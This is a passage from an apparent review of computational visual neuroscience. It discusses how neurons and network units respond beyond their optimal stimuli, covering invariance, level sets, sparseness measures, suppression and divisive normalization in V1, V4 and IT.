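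When the linear part, **b**ᵀ**x**, is small enough to ignore, the optimum is the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue, μ₁, and the curvature of the response towards any other eigenvector is μ₁ − μᵢ. In one unit, the three largest eigenvalues were 6.56, 6.54 and 4.72. At length 1, each eigenvector evokes a response of half its eigenvalue, so turning the stimulus from the first to the second lowers the response only from 3.28 to 3.27, while turning it to the third lowers the response to 2.36. The first eigenvector looked like a Gabor patch and the second like the same patch shifted by a quarter cycle, so this unit has the phase invariance of a complex cell.

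This method can miss a second peak far from the first. Wang and Ponce looked for separate peaks in a version of ResNet50, an image-recognition network, that was trained to resist adversarial images (images with small changes that fool a network). For each of 360 units, they chose several response levels and searched for images at each level that were as different as possible from the unit's peak image. Some searches started at the peak and others at random images. If the images at a given level formed a single connected set, both kinds of search should get equally far from the peak. The searches from random images got farther in every layer, about 1.5 times as far for some middle-layer units and more for units in later layers. This suggests that the units had several separate peaks, although Wang and Ponce had to assume that a search starting at a peak could reach everything connected to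 it.

The peaks in the network's second-to-last layer were also nearly round. At a given response level, the most distant image that a local search found was on average only 1.8 times as far from the peak as the nearest. An experimenter who looked for flat directions around one peak would find little invariance in these units, because many of the very different images that excite them lie on other peaks.

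Wang and Ponce also extracted level sets from two-dimensional maps they had recorded around the optimal images of monkey neurons. One neuron in posterior IT responded most to a round, reddish-pink object. The images that evoked 80 per cent of its maximum response formed a loop around the peak, along which the object's colour moved through the hue circle. Photographs of an orange, a green apple and brown toast also excited the neuron, though less than the peak image. This loop is notable because people can describe how its images differ, which was not true of many of the others, though any isolated peak on such a map has loops around it.

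### Images that all excite a unit but differ from one another

Cadena and colleagues search for a whole batch of images at once. Starting from white noise, they use gradient ascent to maximize

L = Σ yᵢ + α Σ log P(**x**ᵢ) + λ min d(**x**ᵢ, **x**ⱼ),

where yᵢ is the unit's activation for image i, P is the probability of the image under a model of natural images, and d is the distance between two images. The last term pushes apart the two most similar images in the batch. Cadena and colleagues repeat the search with larger and larger values of λ and keep the largest one at which the average activation stays above a threshold. They set this threshold at 80 per cent of the maximum for a model complex cell and 90 per cent for units in image-recognition networks.

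They use the smallest distance because the average can be misleading. Suppose one batch of six striped images consists of two groups of three identical images, with the groups half a cycle apart, and another consists of six images spaced every 60 degrees. The average phase difference between pairs of images is 108 degrees in both batches. But the smallest difference is zero in the first batch and 60 degrees in the second, so only the smallest distance distinguishes the batch that covers the full range of phases.

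For a model complex cell with imperfect phase invariance, four of six images converged on the single best phase when the distance term was left out. Adding the term spread the images evenly over all phases. For all 256 units in one layer of the network VGG-19, the term increased the smallest distance between images by a factor of 2 to 100, while average activation fell by no more than 10 per cent. A network with the same architecture but random weights showed much less invariance, so VGG-19 had acquired its invariance in training. The largest increases may exaggerate how invariant the units were, because if two images in the original batch were almost identical, even a modest spread would multiply the smallest distance many times.

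Some of the VGG-19 units responded strongly to a texture at any phase, such as a dark grid, wherever its lines fell. Others responded strongly to a shape only if it was in a particular place, but its size or colour could vary. Cadena and colleagues found far less phase invariance in the corresponding layers of ResNet-50, although both networks had been trained on the same task.

### Varied images tested in mice

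Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, adapted this method to real neurons. Like Walker and Sinz, they used a digital twin of mouse V1 to find each neuron's optimal image. They then made 20 noisy copies of that image and adjusted them to differ from one another as much as possible, pixel by pixel, while keeping each predicted response to at least 85 per cent of the response to the optimum. All the images had the same average brightness and contrast. They call the resulting images "varied exciting inputs".

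Ding and colleagues used a diversity index to measure how much the images that strongly drove each neuron varied. The index is 0 for an ideal simple cell and 1 for an ideal complex cell, and mouse neurons lay along a continuum between these extremes. For a few neurons, the images differed mainly in phase, as they do for a complex cell. For many others, one part of the receptive field needed a fixed pattern, while the rest responded well to any crop from a particular texture. The researchers called this bipartite invariance.

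Ding and colleagues then showed the images to the same mice. Across 500 neurons chosen for their high diversity, from eight mice, the varied images evoked on average 75 per cent of the response to the optimum, less than the 85 per cent required in the model. In a smaller experiment, only 18 per cent of the images evoked significantly less than 85 per cent, but this is weaker evidence because the individual comparisons were noisy. Their power analysis suggested that a typical image evoked only 64 to 73 per cent. The neurons responded strongly to very different images, but their level sets were probably less extensive than the model predicted.

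The direction of a change to the optimum mattered as well as its size. Ding and colleagues made control images by perturbing the optimum in other directions, and also selected natural images that resembled it. Both kinds of control were closer to the optimum, in pixel distance, than any of the varied images, yet the perturbed images evoked only 55 per cent of the response to the varied images, and the natural images 63 per cent. Two varied images made for the same neuron could usually be told apart from the activity of the V1 population, with a median accuracy of 80 per cent where guessing would give 50, so they did not simply look alike to the mouse because of its poor eyesight.

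The group tested the bipartite description by combining the fixed part of the optimum with random crops of an optimized texture. These images evoked 86 per cent of the response to the original varied images. When the group filled the whole receptive field with texture, as full phase invariance would allow, the response fell to 31 per cent. An experimenter could not have told from the optimum alone which half of it was replaceable.

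The group also found modest support for Hubel and Wiesel's idea that neurons build invariance by pooling less invariant inputs. They used a map of the connections between mouse V1 neurons with recorded responses. In connected pairs, the receiving neuron's diversity index was on average 0.16 higher than the sending neuron's, compared with 0.14 in pairs that came close to each other without forming a synapse. The difference between these averages was statistically significant (p = 0.04) but small, and it came from only 19 sending neurons.

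### Selectivity and tolerance in area V4

Bipartite neurons combine strict selectivity and broad tolerance within one receptive field. Across neurons in monkey V4, the two seem to trade off. Sharpee, Kouh and Reynolds (2013), in *Trade-off between curvature tuning and position invariance in visual area V4*, recorded responses to natural scenes and estimated each neuron's preferred contour and the range of positions over which the neuron kept responding to it. Neurons tuned to more strongly curved contours tolerated smaller changes in position and responded more sparsely to natural scenes.

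Earlier studies disagreed about whether neurons that need a particular combination of features are less tolerant. One difficulty is that selectivity and tolerance both increase from one visual area to the next, so a trade-off between them can appear only when neurons from the same area are compared. Here the optimal stimulus does hint at invariance, since a neuron that prefers a tight curve is likely to tolerate less change in the curve's position. But this is only a tendency across neurons, and it concerns only selectivity for curvature and tolerance to changes in position.

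### Learning a continuous family of images

Twenty images are only a sample from a level set, and a blend of two of them may not belong to it. For example, averaging a complex cell's preferred stripes at phases of 0 and 180 degrees gives a uniform grey. Baroni, Bashiri and colleagues (2023), in *Learning invariance manifolds of visual sensory neurons*, addressed this problem by training a small network to generate a continuous family of images.

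*Learning and Aligning Single-Neuron Invariance Manifolds in Visual Cortex* (Bashiri, Baroni and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this network that takes a pixel's coordinates and an angle z and outputs the pixel's brightness. Computing every pixel at one value of z gives one image, and the image changes gradually with z. The training objective favours images that a digital twin predicts will drive strong responses at all values of z, with similar images at neighbouring values and different ones at distant values. For a complex cell, changing z through a full circle should move the stripes through all their phases. For a simple cell, the images stay nearly the same because any real change would weaken the response.

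Bashiri and colleagues also use the continuous family to compare neurons. They shift, rotate, stretch and shear one neuron's family of images until it excites a second neuron as strongly as possible. The result depends on which neuron's family is used. A simple cell's preferred patch can fully excite a complex cell, but only some of the complex cell's images excite the simple cell. If all phases are equally common among those images, the half-wave model of a simple cell responds at an average of 32 per cent of its peak.

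Bashiri and colleagues applied the method to models of 100 V1 neurons from two macaques, the best predicted of 458. They grouped the neurons by how well each neuron's image family excited the others. Two large groups matched simple and complex cells. Three smaller groups preferred more complicated patterns, including one that responded to checkerboard-like textures and tolerated local changes to them. All five groups contained neurons from both animals. However, Bashiri and colleagues chose the number of groups partly by looking at the images, and they did not show the images to the animals. They acknowledge that the smaller groups could be artefacts of the recordings or data processing.

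### Stretch-and-Squeeze

A network unit that signals an object category may tolerate changes that no single angle can describe. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, introduced a method called Stretch-and-Squeeze to explore such changes without gradients or a digital twin. It begins with a reference image, usually the unit's optimum, and has two objectives:

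- **Stretch:** make the new image as different as possible from the reference, measured either in pixels or in the activity of a chosen layer of the network.
- **Squeeze:** keep the unit's response as close as possible to its response to the reference.

As in Wang and Ponce's recordings, an evolutionary algorithm searches the images that a generative network can make. In each round it tests and ranks 50 candidates. One candidate ranks above another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. If neither is better by this rule, the algorithm prefers the one that better preserves the unit's response. It generates the next round from the best 30 per cent.

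Tausani and colleagues tested 77 units in the final layer of an adversarially trained ResNet50, each of which signals one category of object. When they stretched the images in pixel space, the units' responses fell by 34 per cent on average, although the images were farther from the optimum than two photographs typically are from each other. Rotating, moving or resizing the optimum changed it less, but the most extreme of these changes reduced the response much more.

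A one-third fall in response is large for images that Tausani and colleagues call invariant, and all the response levels that Ding and colleagues aimed for were higher. Tausani and colleagues point out that most of their invariant images still excited the unit more than 99.9 per cent of natural images did. They also reversed the two objectives, looking for the smallest change to the optimum that would most alter the unit's response. The resulting images silenced the units at about a quarter of the invariant images' pixel distance from the optimum. The effect of a change to the optimum therefore depends on its direction as well as its size.

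The group then tested whether other viewers would recognize the invariant images. They used photographs from 12 categories as references and stretched them at three stages of both a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet50. They flashed each image for 50 milliseconds to 25 people, who chose one of the 12 categories. People recognized the adversarially trained network's invariant images more often than the standard network's. But recognition of the adversarially trained network's images worsened when the stretching took place in deeper layers, whereas the standard network's most recognizable images came from its deepest layer.

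The adversarially trained network's invariant images show that it categorizes some images that people find hard to classify. Its optimal images alone would not have revealed this difference, because people had recognized them about as well as real photographs. Other adversarially trained networks showed the same pattern of recognition as the human viewers, while standard networks matched the viewers less consistently.

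### Whether rerunning the optimizer is enough

In some cases, an experimenter can do without these methods by running an ordinary optimizer from many starting points and comparing the results. A perfect complex cell responds equally well to every phase, so different starts can end at different phases. Random starts can also find separate peaks, as they did in Wang and Ponce's search of ResNet50.

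Restarts are much less useful when a unit is almost invariant, because the optimizer climbs whatever slope remains. In the example of 36 + 4 cos φ, a difference of a few spikes per second brings nearly every run to the same phase. Agreement between restarts is therefore evidence for a single peak, but it does not show that the peak is narrow. Walker and Sinz's searches in mouse V1 led to much the same image from different starts, yet Ding and colleagues later found neurons in the same area that responded strongly to a wide variety of images.

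Tausani and colleagues tested the objection by removing the stretch objective, so that their algorithm only had to match the optimum's response. Repeated runs produced different images, but they stayed about as far from the optimum as the random starting images. With both objectives, the images moved much further away. They also differed more from one another than repeated optimal images did when the stretching took place in the middle or late layers. The group did not report the same advantage for stretching in pixel space, perhaps because their method, unlike Cadena's, moves each image as far as possible from one reference without forcing the images apart from each other.

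### How far the results depend on the model and the distance measure

A digital twin can mispredict a neuron's responses to images for which there are no recordings, and a search for extreme images is likely to find some of these errors. Comparing several models is a partial check. Ding and colleagues obtained similar sets of images for each neuron when they changed the twin's architecture, its random starting weights or the synthesis method. Bashiri and colleagues found that image families learned from one model excited the same neurons in a second model 89 per cent as strongly as the second model's own families did. But models trained on the same recordings may share mistakes, so the 75 per cent response that Ding and colleagues measured in living mice is stronger evidence.

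Stretch-and-Squeeze could use recorded responses instead of the twin. In simulations, it gave similar images when it measured distance with only 100 units from a layer. This is encouraging because physiologists record only a small fraction of the neurons in any area. Tausani and colleagues have not yet tried it in animals, where noisy responses and short recording sessions would make the search harder.

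Which differences count as large depends on the distance measure. In the same ResNet50 units, stretching in pixel space mostly changed brightness and contrast, stretching in a middle layer changed texture and colour, and stretching in a deep layer changed the viewpoint or the number of objects. Each search found images that drove the unit strongly, but experimenters who ran different searches would describe its invariance differently. In mouse V1, by contrast, Ding and colleagues obtained similar images whether they measured distance in pixels or in the predicted activity of the neural population. Pixel distance may be reasonable for an early visual area, but it is a poor guide to the invariances of units that respond to whole objects.

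## How a unit's responses are spread over ordinary stimuli

Most of what an animal sees in a day is far from any given neuron's optimal stimulus, even for a neuron with a large and varied set of near-optimal stimuli. The neuron has some response to all of it, even if that response is silence. The distribution of a unit's responses over a large set of stimuli shows whether the strongest responses make up most of its activity or only a small fraction.

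Suppose an experimenter shows the same 100 images to three units, and the same two images drive each unit to its peak of 60 spikes/s. Unit A is silent for the other 98. Unit B fires at 20 spikes/s to all 98. Unit C fires at 40 spikes/s to 24 of them, at 30 spikes/s to 48, at 20 spikes/s to another 24, and not at all to the last two. If the experimenter looked only at each unit's top two images, all three units would get the same description.

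Lifetime sparseness is how small a share of stimuli accounts for a unit's activity. A common measure is

a = (mean of r)² / (mean of r²),

where r is the response to each stimulus. If a unit fires equally to some share of the stimuli and is silent for the rest, a equals that share, and if it fires equally to everything, a is 1. A low value therefore means a sparse unit. Unit A has a mean response of 1.2 spikes/s and a mean square of 72, so a = 1.44/72 = 0.02. Unit B has a mean of 20.8 and a mean square of 464, so a = 0.93.

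Skewness measures how lopsided the distribution is. It is the average of ((r − m)/s)³, where r is a response, m is the mean response and s is the standard deviation. Cubing gives large deviations more weight and keeps their sign, so a few responses far above the mean produce a high positive value.

| Unit | Mean response (spikes/s) | a | Skewness | Share of spikes from the two best images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
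| A | 1.2 | 0.02 | 6.9 | 100% |
| B | 20.8 | 0.93 | 6.9 | 6% |
| C | 30 | 0.91 | 0 | 4% |

The two measures give conflicting results for unit B, whose responses are unit A's scaled down and raised by 20 spikes/s. Adding a constant to every response changes *a* but not skewness. If unit B fires at 20 spikes/s for a blank screen, subtracting that baseline before computing *a* lowers it to 0.02. Unit B is very active, but its responses distinguish only two images from the rest, whereas unit C's responses distinguish among nearly all of them.

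Neither measure depends on which stimuli evoke which responses. The raised and squared units in the four-unit example both have an a of 0.67, although they respond in opposite ways when light and dark are swapped. Both measures do depend on the set of stimuli shown. A cell that responds equally to every face and to nothing else has an a of 1 if the experimenter shows only faces, and 0.1 if a tenth of the pictures are faces.

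### From sparse to graded neurons in monkey V1 and V4

Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, used models to estimate response distributions over more images than a recording session allows. They recorded 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4, each area in two macaques, while the monkeys looked at thousands of natural images for 120 milliseconds each. They then trained digital twins on the recordings and kept the neurons whose average responses to new images correlated above 0.4 with the model's predictions. This left 443 neurons in V1 (98 per cent) and 205 in V4 (52 per cent). For each of these neurons, they predicted the responses to 1.2 million photographs and computed the skewness of those predicted responses.

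Neurons in V1 and V4 ranged continuously from very sparse to graded, and the two areas had similar distributions. For convenience, the group called neurons with a skewness below 2 non-sparse, which included 315 of the V1 neurons (71 per cent) and 168 of the V4 neurons (82 per cent).

The threshold of 2 is the skewness of an exponential distribution, in which each higher response level is rarer than the last by a constant factor. For a given mean firing rate, this distribution has the highest entropy, meaning that the responses are as varied as that mean allows. Karantzas and colleagues cite Baddeley, Abbott and colleagues (1997), who found roughly exponential spike counts in both V1 and IT. A unit with exponentially distributed responses has an a of 0.5. It fires about 10 per cent of its spikes to its best 2 per cent of images, and about a third to its best tenth. So even a neuron on the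 border of the sparse group would fire most of its spikes to images well short of its optimum.

Across neurons, the skewness values from the model correlated moderately with the skewness of recorded responses to the repeated test images, at 0.54 in V1 and 0.66 in V4. But the recorded values are themselves rough. The V1 test set had only 75 images, so a neuron that responds to 2 per cent of images would be expected to respond to one or two of them, and might respond to none. The continuum across the population is probably real, but the position of any single neuron on it is less certain.

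### Baseline firing and the floor at zero

Neurons that fired more to a plain grey screen tended to have less skewed responses. Their median response to natural images was also higher, so their responses fluctuated above and below the baseline instead of only rising from it. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change skewness, so the link between grey-screen firing and skewness is not an artefact of measuring responses relative to baseline.

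One likely reason is that a firing rate cannot fall below zero. If every response of unit C drops by 40 spikes/s, stopping at zero, the unit fires at 20 spikes/s to its two best images and is silent for the other 98. Its a is now 0.02 and its skewness 6.9, the same as unit A's. A higher firing threshold can thus make a graded unit sparse without changing what it prefers, but its spikes no longer distinguish among the images that fall below the threshold.

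A low baseline does not guarantee sparseness. Neurons with little baseline firing varied widely in skewness, a variation that Karantzas and colleagues attribute to how common each neuron's preferred feature is in natural scenes. For example, a neuron with a low baseline that is tuned to coarse stripes will still fire often, because coarse stripes are common.

### Between the most and the least activating image

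Karantzas and colleagues tested whether the graded responses of non-sparse neurons follow something in the images. For each neuron, they took the photographs that activated it most and least, and measured how alike the images in each group were with DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgements of similarity. The ten most activating images resembled one another more than they resembled random images, and so did the ten least activating ones, to a similar degree. This held for all 168 non-sparse V4 neurons. In V1, it was statistically significant for the most activating images in 293 of 315 neurons and for the least activating images in 281.

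As a control, the group simulated an idealized simple cell and an idealized complex cell with the same Gabor filter. The simple cell's least activating images had the preferred orientation but a shifted phase. This resembles the raised unit, whose worst stimulus is its best one with light and dark swapped. The complex cell's least activating images had nothing in common. Real V1 neurons matched neither pattern, since their least activating images also differed from the best ones in orientation, stripe width or texture. The control rules out these two textbook models, but not a more elaborate V1 model in which neighbouring neurons inhibit one another.

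The group then asked whether responses changed gradually between the two extremes. For each V4 neuron, they measured how similar 200,000 computer-rendered images were to the neuron's most and least activating images, and fitted the predicted responses with a linear function of the two similarities. On average, the fit explained 23 per cent of the variance for non-sparse neurons and 13 per cent for sparse ones. With random images in place of both extremes, these figures fell to 4 and 2 per cent. Replacing only the most activating image made the fit worse for both kinds of neuron, while replacing only the least activating one made it worse just for non-sparse neurons.

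Karantzas and colleagues conclude that these two features approximate V4 responses well, but an R² of 0.23 suggests this is an overstatement. The fit used the model's predicted responses, which contained no trial-to-trial noise, so a linear combination of the two similarities left more than three quarters of the variance unexplained even without noise. Some gradient was also to be expected, since any smooth response function falls as images become less like its maximum. It is more informative that the least activating image improved the prediction for one group of neurons and not for the other. The difference between 23 and 13 per cent is harder to interpret, because a straight-line fit does badly whenever most responses are close to zero, even if the neuron responds reliably to its preferred feature.

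The images that most activated one neuron tended to evoke either strong or weak responses in other neurons in the same area, with fewer intermediate responses than random images evoked. Images chosen for one monkey's neurons had the same effect on the predicted responses of the other monkey's neurons. An image that is optimal for one unit can therefore rank at the bottom for another.

The group also modelled 561 neurons in V1 and 438 in two neighbouring visual areas, recorded from eight mice. They again found a continuum of skewness, less skewed responses in neurons with higher baselines, and coherent images at both ends of the ranking. Predicted and recorded skewness correlated more strongly than in the monkeys, at 0.80 to 0.83. However, the mouse data included only neurons that fired reliably while the animal watched the images, which could have excluded some of the sparsest cells.

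### Objections from the reviewers

eLife's editors called the evidence for dual-feature selectivity, the group's name for tuning to one exciting and one suppressing feature, "compelling". The published reviews are also favourable but contain several objections. One reviewer thought the model failed to capture enough V4 neurons to cast doubt on the V4 results. The group replied that V4 neurons have more complex tuning and that the model did not include the surroundings of each image or the images shown before it. They had analysed only well-predicted neurons, and prediction accuracy was only weakly related to skewness. This suggests that the selection did not greatly bias the sparseness results, but the excluded half could still differ from the rest in other ways.

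The same reviewer questioned the control for contrast. The group had scaled all images to the same total contrast within the receptive field, which is a fair match for a neuron that sums its inputs linearly, but a nonlinear neuron may respond more when the same contrast is concentrated in a few edges. The group accepted this and softened the claim. The objection matters most for the lowest-ranked images, which might evoke little firing because they are ineffective in general and not because they contain a feature the neuron is tuned against.

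The reviewer also doubted that "dual-feature selectivity" was a major conceptual advance, because physiologists already knew that natural images can suppress neurons selectively. A second reviewer asked for examples of neurons near the threshold of 2, because the paper illustrated only clear-cut cases. The group answered that the findings did not depend on the exact threshold. They revised the text but added no new analyses.

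Karantzas and colleagues acknowledge that most of their results are predictions. They checked the predicted extremes with separately trained models, including one with a different architecture for V4, and their predictions agreed. For a more direct check, they looked up each neuron's recorded responses to the test images that the model ranked highest and lowest. In non-sparse neurons, the predicted best image evoked a strong response and the predicted worst image evoked a response below baseline. In sparse neurons, the model identified the best image but did no better than chance with the worst, presumably because nearly all the weak responses were the same. Gondur and colleagues have tested suppression more directly in V4.

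### The case for sparse coding

The traditional description of a unit like A is nearly complete, because the unit fires only to its optimal stimuli. Sparse neurons in V4 come close to this, in that their least activating images carried almost no information about their responses.

The clearest examples may be in the human brain. Cao (2025) describes identity neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus, deep structures involved in emotion and memory, that respond selectively to many different pictures of one person. Naming the person mostly describes when such a neuron fires. A single optimal photograph would be less informative because it could not show that other photographs of the same person also make the neuron fire.

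Sparse coding also has an economic argument behind it. Spikes cost energy, and *Diversity priors for learning early visual features* traces the idea to Barlow's proposal that the visual cortex removes redundancy from its input. Karantzas and colleagues argue on the other side that graded neurons may carry more information. They use the formula

I = H(r) − H(r | x),

where H(r) is the entropy of the responses over all stimuli, H(r | x) is the entropy that remains when the stimulus x is known, and I is the information the response carries about the stimulus. Without noise the second term is zero, and the three example units can be compared directly. Units A and B each carry 0.14 bits per image, and unit C carries 1.7. Unit B therefore gains nothing from firing 17 times as many spikes as unit A. Unit C carries 12 times as much information as unit A but needs 25 times as many spikes, so if each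 image stays on for a second, unit A is about twice as efficient per spike.

Noise would make unit C's responses harder to tell apart than unit A's. In 120 milliseconds, unit C's rates of 20, 30 and 40 spikes/s give expected counts of only 2.4, 3.6 and 4.8, so the actual counts overlap heavily from one presentation to the next. Unit A's expected counts are 7.2 and 0, which are easy to distinguish. Whether graded tuning helps depends on how long the brain can count spikes, how many neurons it can pool and how much energy each spike uses. Karantzas and colleagues present the benefit of graded tuning as a hypothesis and add that it shrinks if the exciting and suppressing features are rare or tend to occur together.

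Some recordings suggest much sparser activity in V1. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer of awake monkeys* describes the responses of about 1,000 neurons in each of two macaques to 2,250 natural images. *Natural images are reliably represented by sparse and variable populations of neurons in visual cortex* reports sparse responses in anaesthetised mice. Both studies used calcium imaging, which detects the rise in calcium inside a neuron when it fires but tends to miss isolated spikes and drops in firing. The macaque study also imaged only one layer of cortex and counted cells as active only if their brightness was at least three standard deviations above baseline. Electrode recordings have the opposite bias because they detect neurons by their spikes and easily miss those that hardly ever fire. The two methods may be sampling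 different parts of the same continuum.

Population sparseness, the subject of the macaque study's title, also differs from lifetime sparseness: it is how small a share of the neurons responds to a given image. If two of 100 units fire to every image and the rest never fire, each image activates only 2 per cent of the population, but no unit is selective for anything. In a less extreme case, a population can be sparse on average while some of its members respond to nearly everything.

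### More elaborate optima, equal sparseness

Optimal stimuli become more elaborate from V1 to V4 and IT. *Balanced Increases in Selectivity and Tolerance Produce Constant Sparseness along the Ventral Visual Stream* (Rust and DiCarlo, 2012) found that neurons at later stages nonetheless respond to about as many images as neurons at earlier stages. Later neurons require more specific combinations of features, which by itself would make their responses sparser, but they also tolerate more variation in how those features appear, which offsets the effect.

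Suppose a unit responds to a curved edge at one position, and 100 of 10,000 images contain the edge there. A later unit responds only when the edge also has a red surface next to it, as it does in 20 of those images. If the later unit responds to this combination at any of five positions, and the combination appears at each position in a different set of 20 images, it responds to 100 images in total. Its optimal stimulus looks far more specialized than the first unit's, but the two units respond equally often. Karantzas and colleagues found similar distributions in V1 and V4, which fits this account.

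Neurons within an area need not all strike the same balance, even if there is balance between areas. *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions* reports that IT neurons with sparse responses to a diverse set of images also tended to be sharply tuned when the images changed gradually from one shape to another. The correlation between the two kinds of sparseness was 0.78, even after subtracting each neuron's spontaneous firing. One example neuron that responded sparsely was also sharply tuned for size, position and orientation, while a neuron that responded to many images was broadly tuned for all three. So a neuron's response distribution, unlike its optimum alone, gives a hint about its tuning width along untested dimensions.

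### What face cells do when there is no face

Physiologists study face cells almost entirely with faces, but Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) point out that these cells also respond more weakly to clocks, fruit and single eyes. Vinken and colleagues predicted how strongly a cell favours faces from its graded responses to objects. Those responses also held information about the cell's tuning that its responses to real faces did not. Colour and simple shape properties could not explain the link between a cell's responses to objects and its responses to faces.

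This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the cell detects faces and responds to other things only when they look like faces. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* raises a further difficulty, using pictures of objects in which people see faces, such as a building with two windows for eyes. People had rated each picture for how easily they saw a face in it. The researchers compared the ten least face-like illusory faces with the ten most face-like ordinary objects, so that both sets had an average rating of about 3 out of 10. Face cells still responded more to the illusory faces. The difference was small, about 0.15 standard deviations, but a cell that signalled how face-like people find a picture should have responded equally to both sets.

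A cell can respond even when its preferred stimulus is hidden. In *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, face cells in two monkeys responded to the part of a picture where an object covered a person's face, and they responded more to it than to parts where no face belonged. An experimenter who knew only that the cells respond best to a visible face would not have predicted this.

Because a face cell has different axes for objects and faces, its weaker responses may not show which face it favours. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* reports both axes, and also reports that responses to faces became sparser about 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared, as the face axis changed direction. A distribution compiled from all the spikes in a face presentation therefore mixes a broader early response with a sparser later one.

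## Stimuli that push a unit below its baseline

A search for the strongest response can only find what excites a unit. Suppose each stimulus changes a unit's input by some amount, the drive, and the unit fires at

r = max(0, b + drive),

where b is its baseline and the max keeps the rate from falling below zero. Two units with different baselines then respond to the same three drives as follows.

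| Drive (spikes/s) | Unit with b = 20 | Unit with b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| +30 | 50 | 30 |
| 0 | 20 | 0 |
| −30 | 0 | 0 |

The second unit receives as much suppression as the first, but its firing rate is the same for the suppressing stimulus as for a neutral one. Even the first unit's firing rate reflects only part of its suppression, since a drive of −20 would already silence it.

An experimenter who looks only for the maximum can miss suppression even when a unit's baseline is high. Suppose a stimulus contains an amount p of one pattern and q of another, where p, q ≥ 0 and p² + q² ≤ 1. Unit A has a drive of 30p and ignores the second pattern. Unit B has a drive of 30p − 30q, so the second pattern suppresses it. Both units have the same optimum, p = 1 and q = 0, and with a baseline of 20 spikes/s both reach 50 spikes/s there. The second pattern is missing from unit A's optimum because it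 would leave less power for the first pattern, and from unit B's because it would also suppress the response. When the experimenter shows the second pattern alone, unit A stays at 20 spikes/s and unit B falls silent.

Searching for the minimum response instead of the maximum works only if the unit's baseline is above zero. In a unit with b = 0, gradient descent stops as soon as the response reaches zero, because no further change to the image can reduce it. An experimenter can instead excite the unit with one stimulus and add a second, as Hubel and Wiesel did with spots of light. If the two stimuli have drives of +30 and −15, adding the second cuts this unit's response from 30 to 15 spikes/s.

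### Gain control and suppression by a feature

The classic experiment of this kind uses two gratings (patterns of parallel stripes). A V1 cell that responds well to vertical stripes usually fires less when horizontal stripes are laid over them, an effect called cross-orientation suppression. *Effect of Cross-Orientation Normalization on Different Neural Measures* notes that the horizontal stripes evoke little or no response on their own. The standard explanation for the suppression is divisive normalization, a general form of gain control in which the activity of many nearby neurons divides each neuron's response, although the effect looks like inhibition by one particular feature.

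Burg, Cadena and colleagues (2021), in *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex*, write the response of neuron l as

zₗ = yₗⁿ / (σⁿ + Σₖ pₖₗ yₖⁿ),

where yₗ is the neuron's own drive, the yₖ are the drives of the neurons in the pool, pₖₗ is the weight of neuron k in the pool, and σ sets how much drive the neuron needs before its response levels off. (In the full model n and σ can differ between neurons.) For example, take n = 2, σ = 10, a maximum rate of 60 spikes/s and equal weights. If vertical stripes give the cell a drive of 20, it fires at 60 × 400/(100 + 400) = 48 spikes/s. Horizontal stripes that give other neurons a drive of 20 add another 400 to the denominator, and the response falls to 27. Shown alone, they leave the numerator at zero, so the cell does not respond.

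Gain control, which divides a unit's response by the activity of surrounding neurons, can also push the unit below its baseline. Suppose the division applies to the baseline too, so that r = (20 + drive)/(1 + pool), where pool is the surrounding activity. A blank screen gives 20 spikes/s, while any busy image that lacks the preferred feature but raises the pool to 1 gives 10. Firing below baseline therefore doesn't by itself show that a unit is tuned against a particular feature. If the pool weights all neurons equally, the images that suppress one unit should have little in common beyond strong contrast and the absence of its preferred feature, and they should suppress most other units too. If a particular feature suppresses the unit, its worst images should resemble one another and differ from those of other units.

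Early experiments mostly supported an unselective pool. Burg and colleagues review studies in which masks of nearly every orientation suppressed V1 cells, though there were exceptions, such as three of 14 cells that were suppressed most by a mask close to their preferred orientation. They then fitted the equation, including the pool's weights, to 166 V1 neurons' responses to natural images and textures. The neurons came from two monkeys, and the pool consisted of 32 learned filters. Filters within 10 degrees of a given filter's preferred orientation contributed 2.3 times as much to its normalization as filters at right angles to it.

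This selectivity improved the predictions only slightly. A model without normalization explained 46.6 per cent of the variance that the stimuli could account for, a model with equal normalization weights 48.9 per cent, and the model with learned weights 49.6 per cent. The selectivity also doesn't give a cell a distinct anti-preferred stimulus, because the strongest normalization comes from features similar to the one the cell prefers. Horizontal stripes probably reveal the suppression so clearly because they activate the normalization pool of a cell that prefers vertical stripes without exciting the cell itself.

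Researchers disagree about whether cross-orientation suppression requires a pool of cortical neurons. *Functional implications of orientation maps in primary visual cortex* reproduces recordings from cats with a model in which much of the suppression arises in the thalamus, the relay between the eye and the cortex. The strength of the suppression also varies widely between cells. To match the average strength, *The statistics of how natural images drive the responses of neurons* gives contrast at a cell's preferred orientations a weight of 0.6 in the normalization and contrast at other orientations 0.4.

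### Two-tailed responses in V4

Gratings vary in only a few ways, so these experiments cannot show which natural images suppress a neuron. Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Tails*, looked for such images in V4. They recorded from a 96-electrode array in each of two macaques while flashing natural images for about 100 milliseconds each, separated by 100 milliseconds of grey screen. The median skewness of the responses was 0.87 across 219 neurons, compared with 2.06 for units in a middle layer of ResNet50, which researchers often use to predict V4 responses.

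Gondur and colleagues call response distributions with low skewness two-tailed because they extend in both directions from the typical response. Most of the network units were one-tailed, with many responses near zero and a few large ones. Like most image-recognition networks, ResNet50 passes each unit's summed input through a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The unit's response is therefore max(0, b + drive), where b is learned in training.

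In public recordings from other laboratories, the median skewness was 1.17 in V1, 0.41 in V4 and 0.69 in IT. In ResNet50, it rose from 0.99 in an early layer to 4.43 in a late one. However, the contrast between brains and networks depends on the network. The median was 2.02 in AlexNet, 0.94 in Xception and 0.44 in NASNet-Mobile, which is close to V4. Gondur and colleagues suspect that NASNet-Mobile's many additions between layers keep its units' input well above zero, which amounts to a high baseline.

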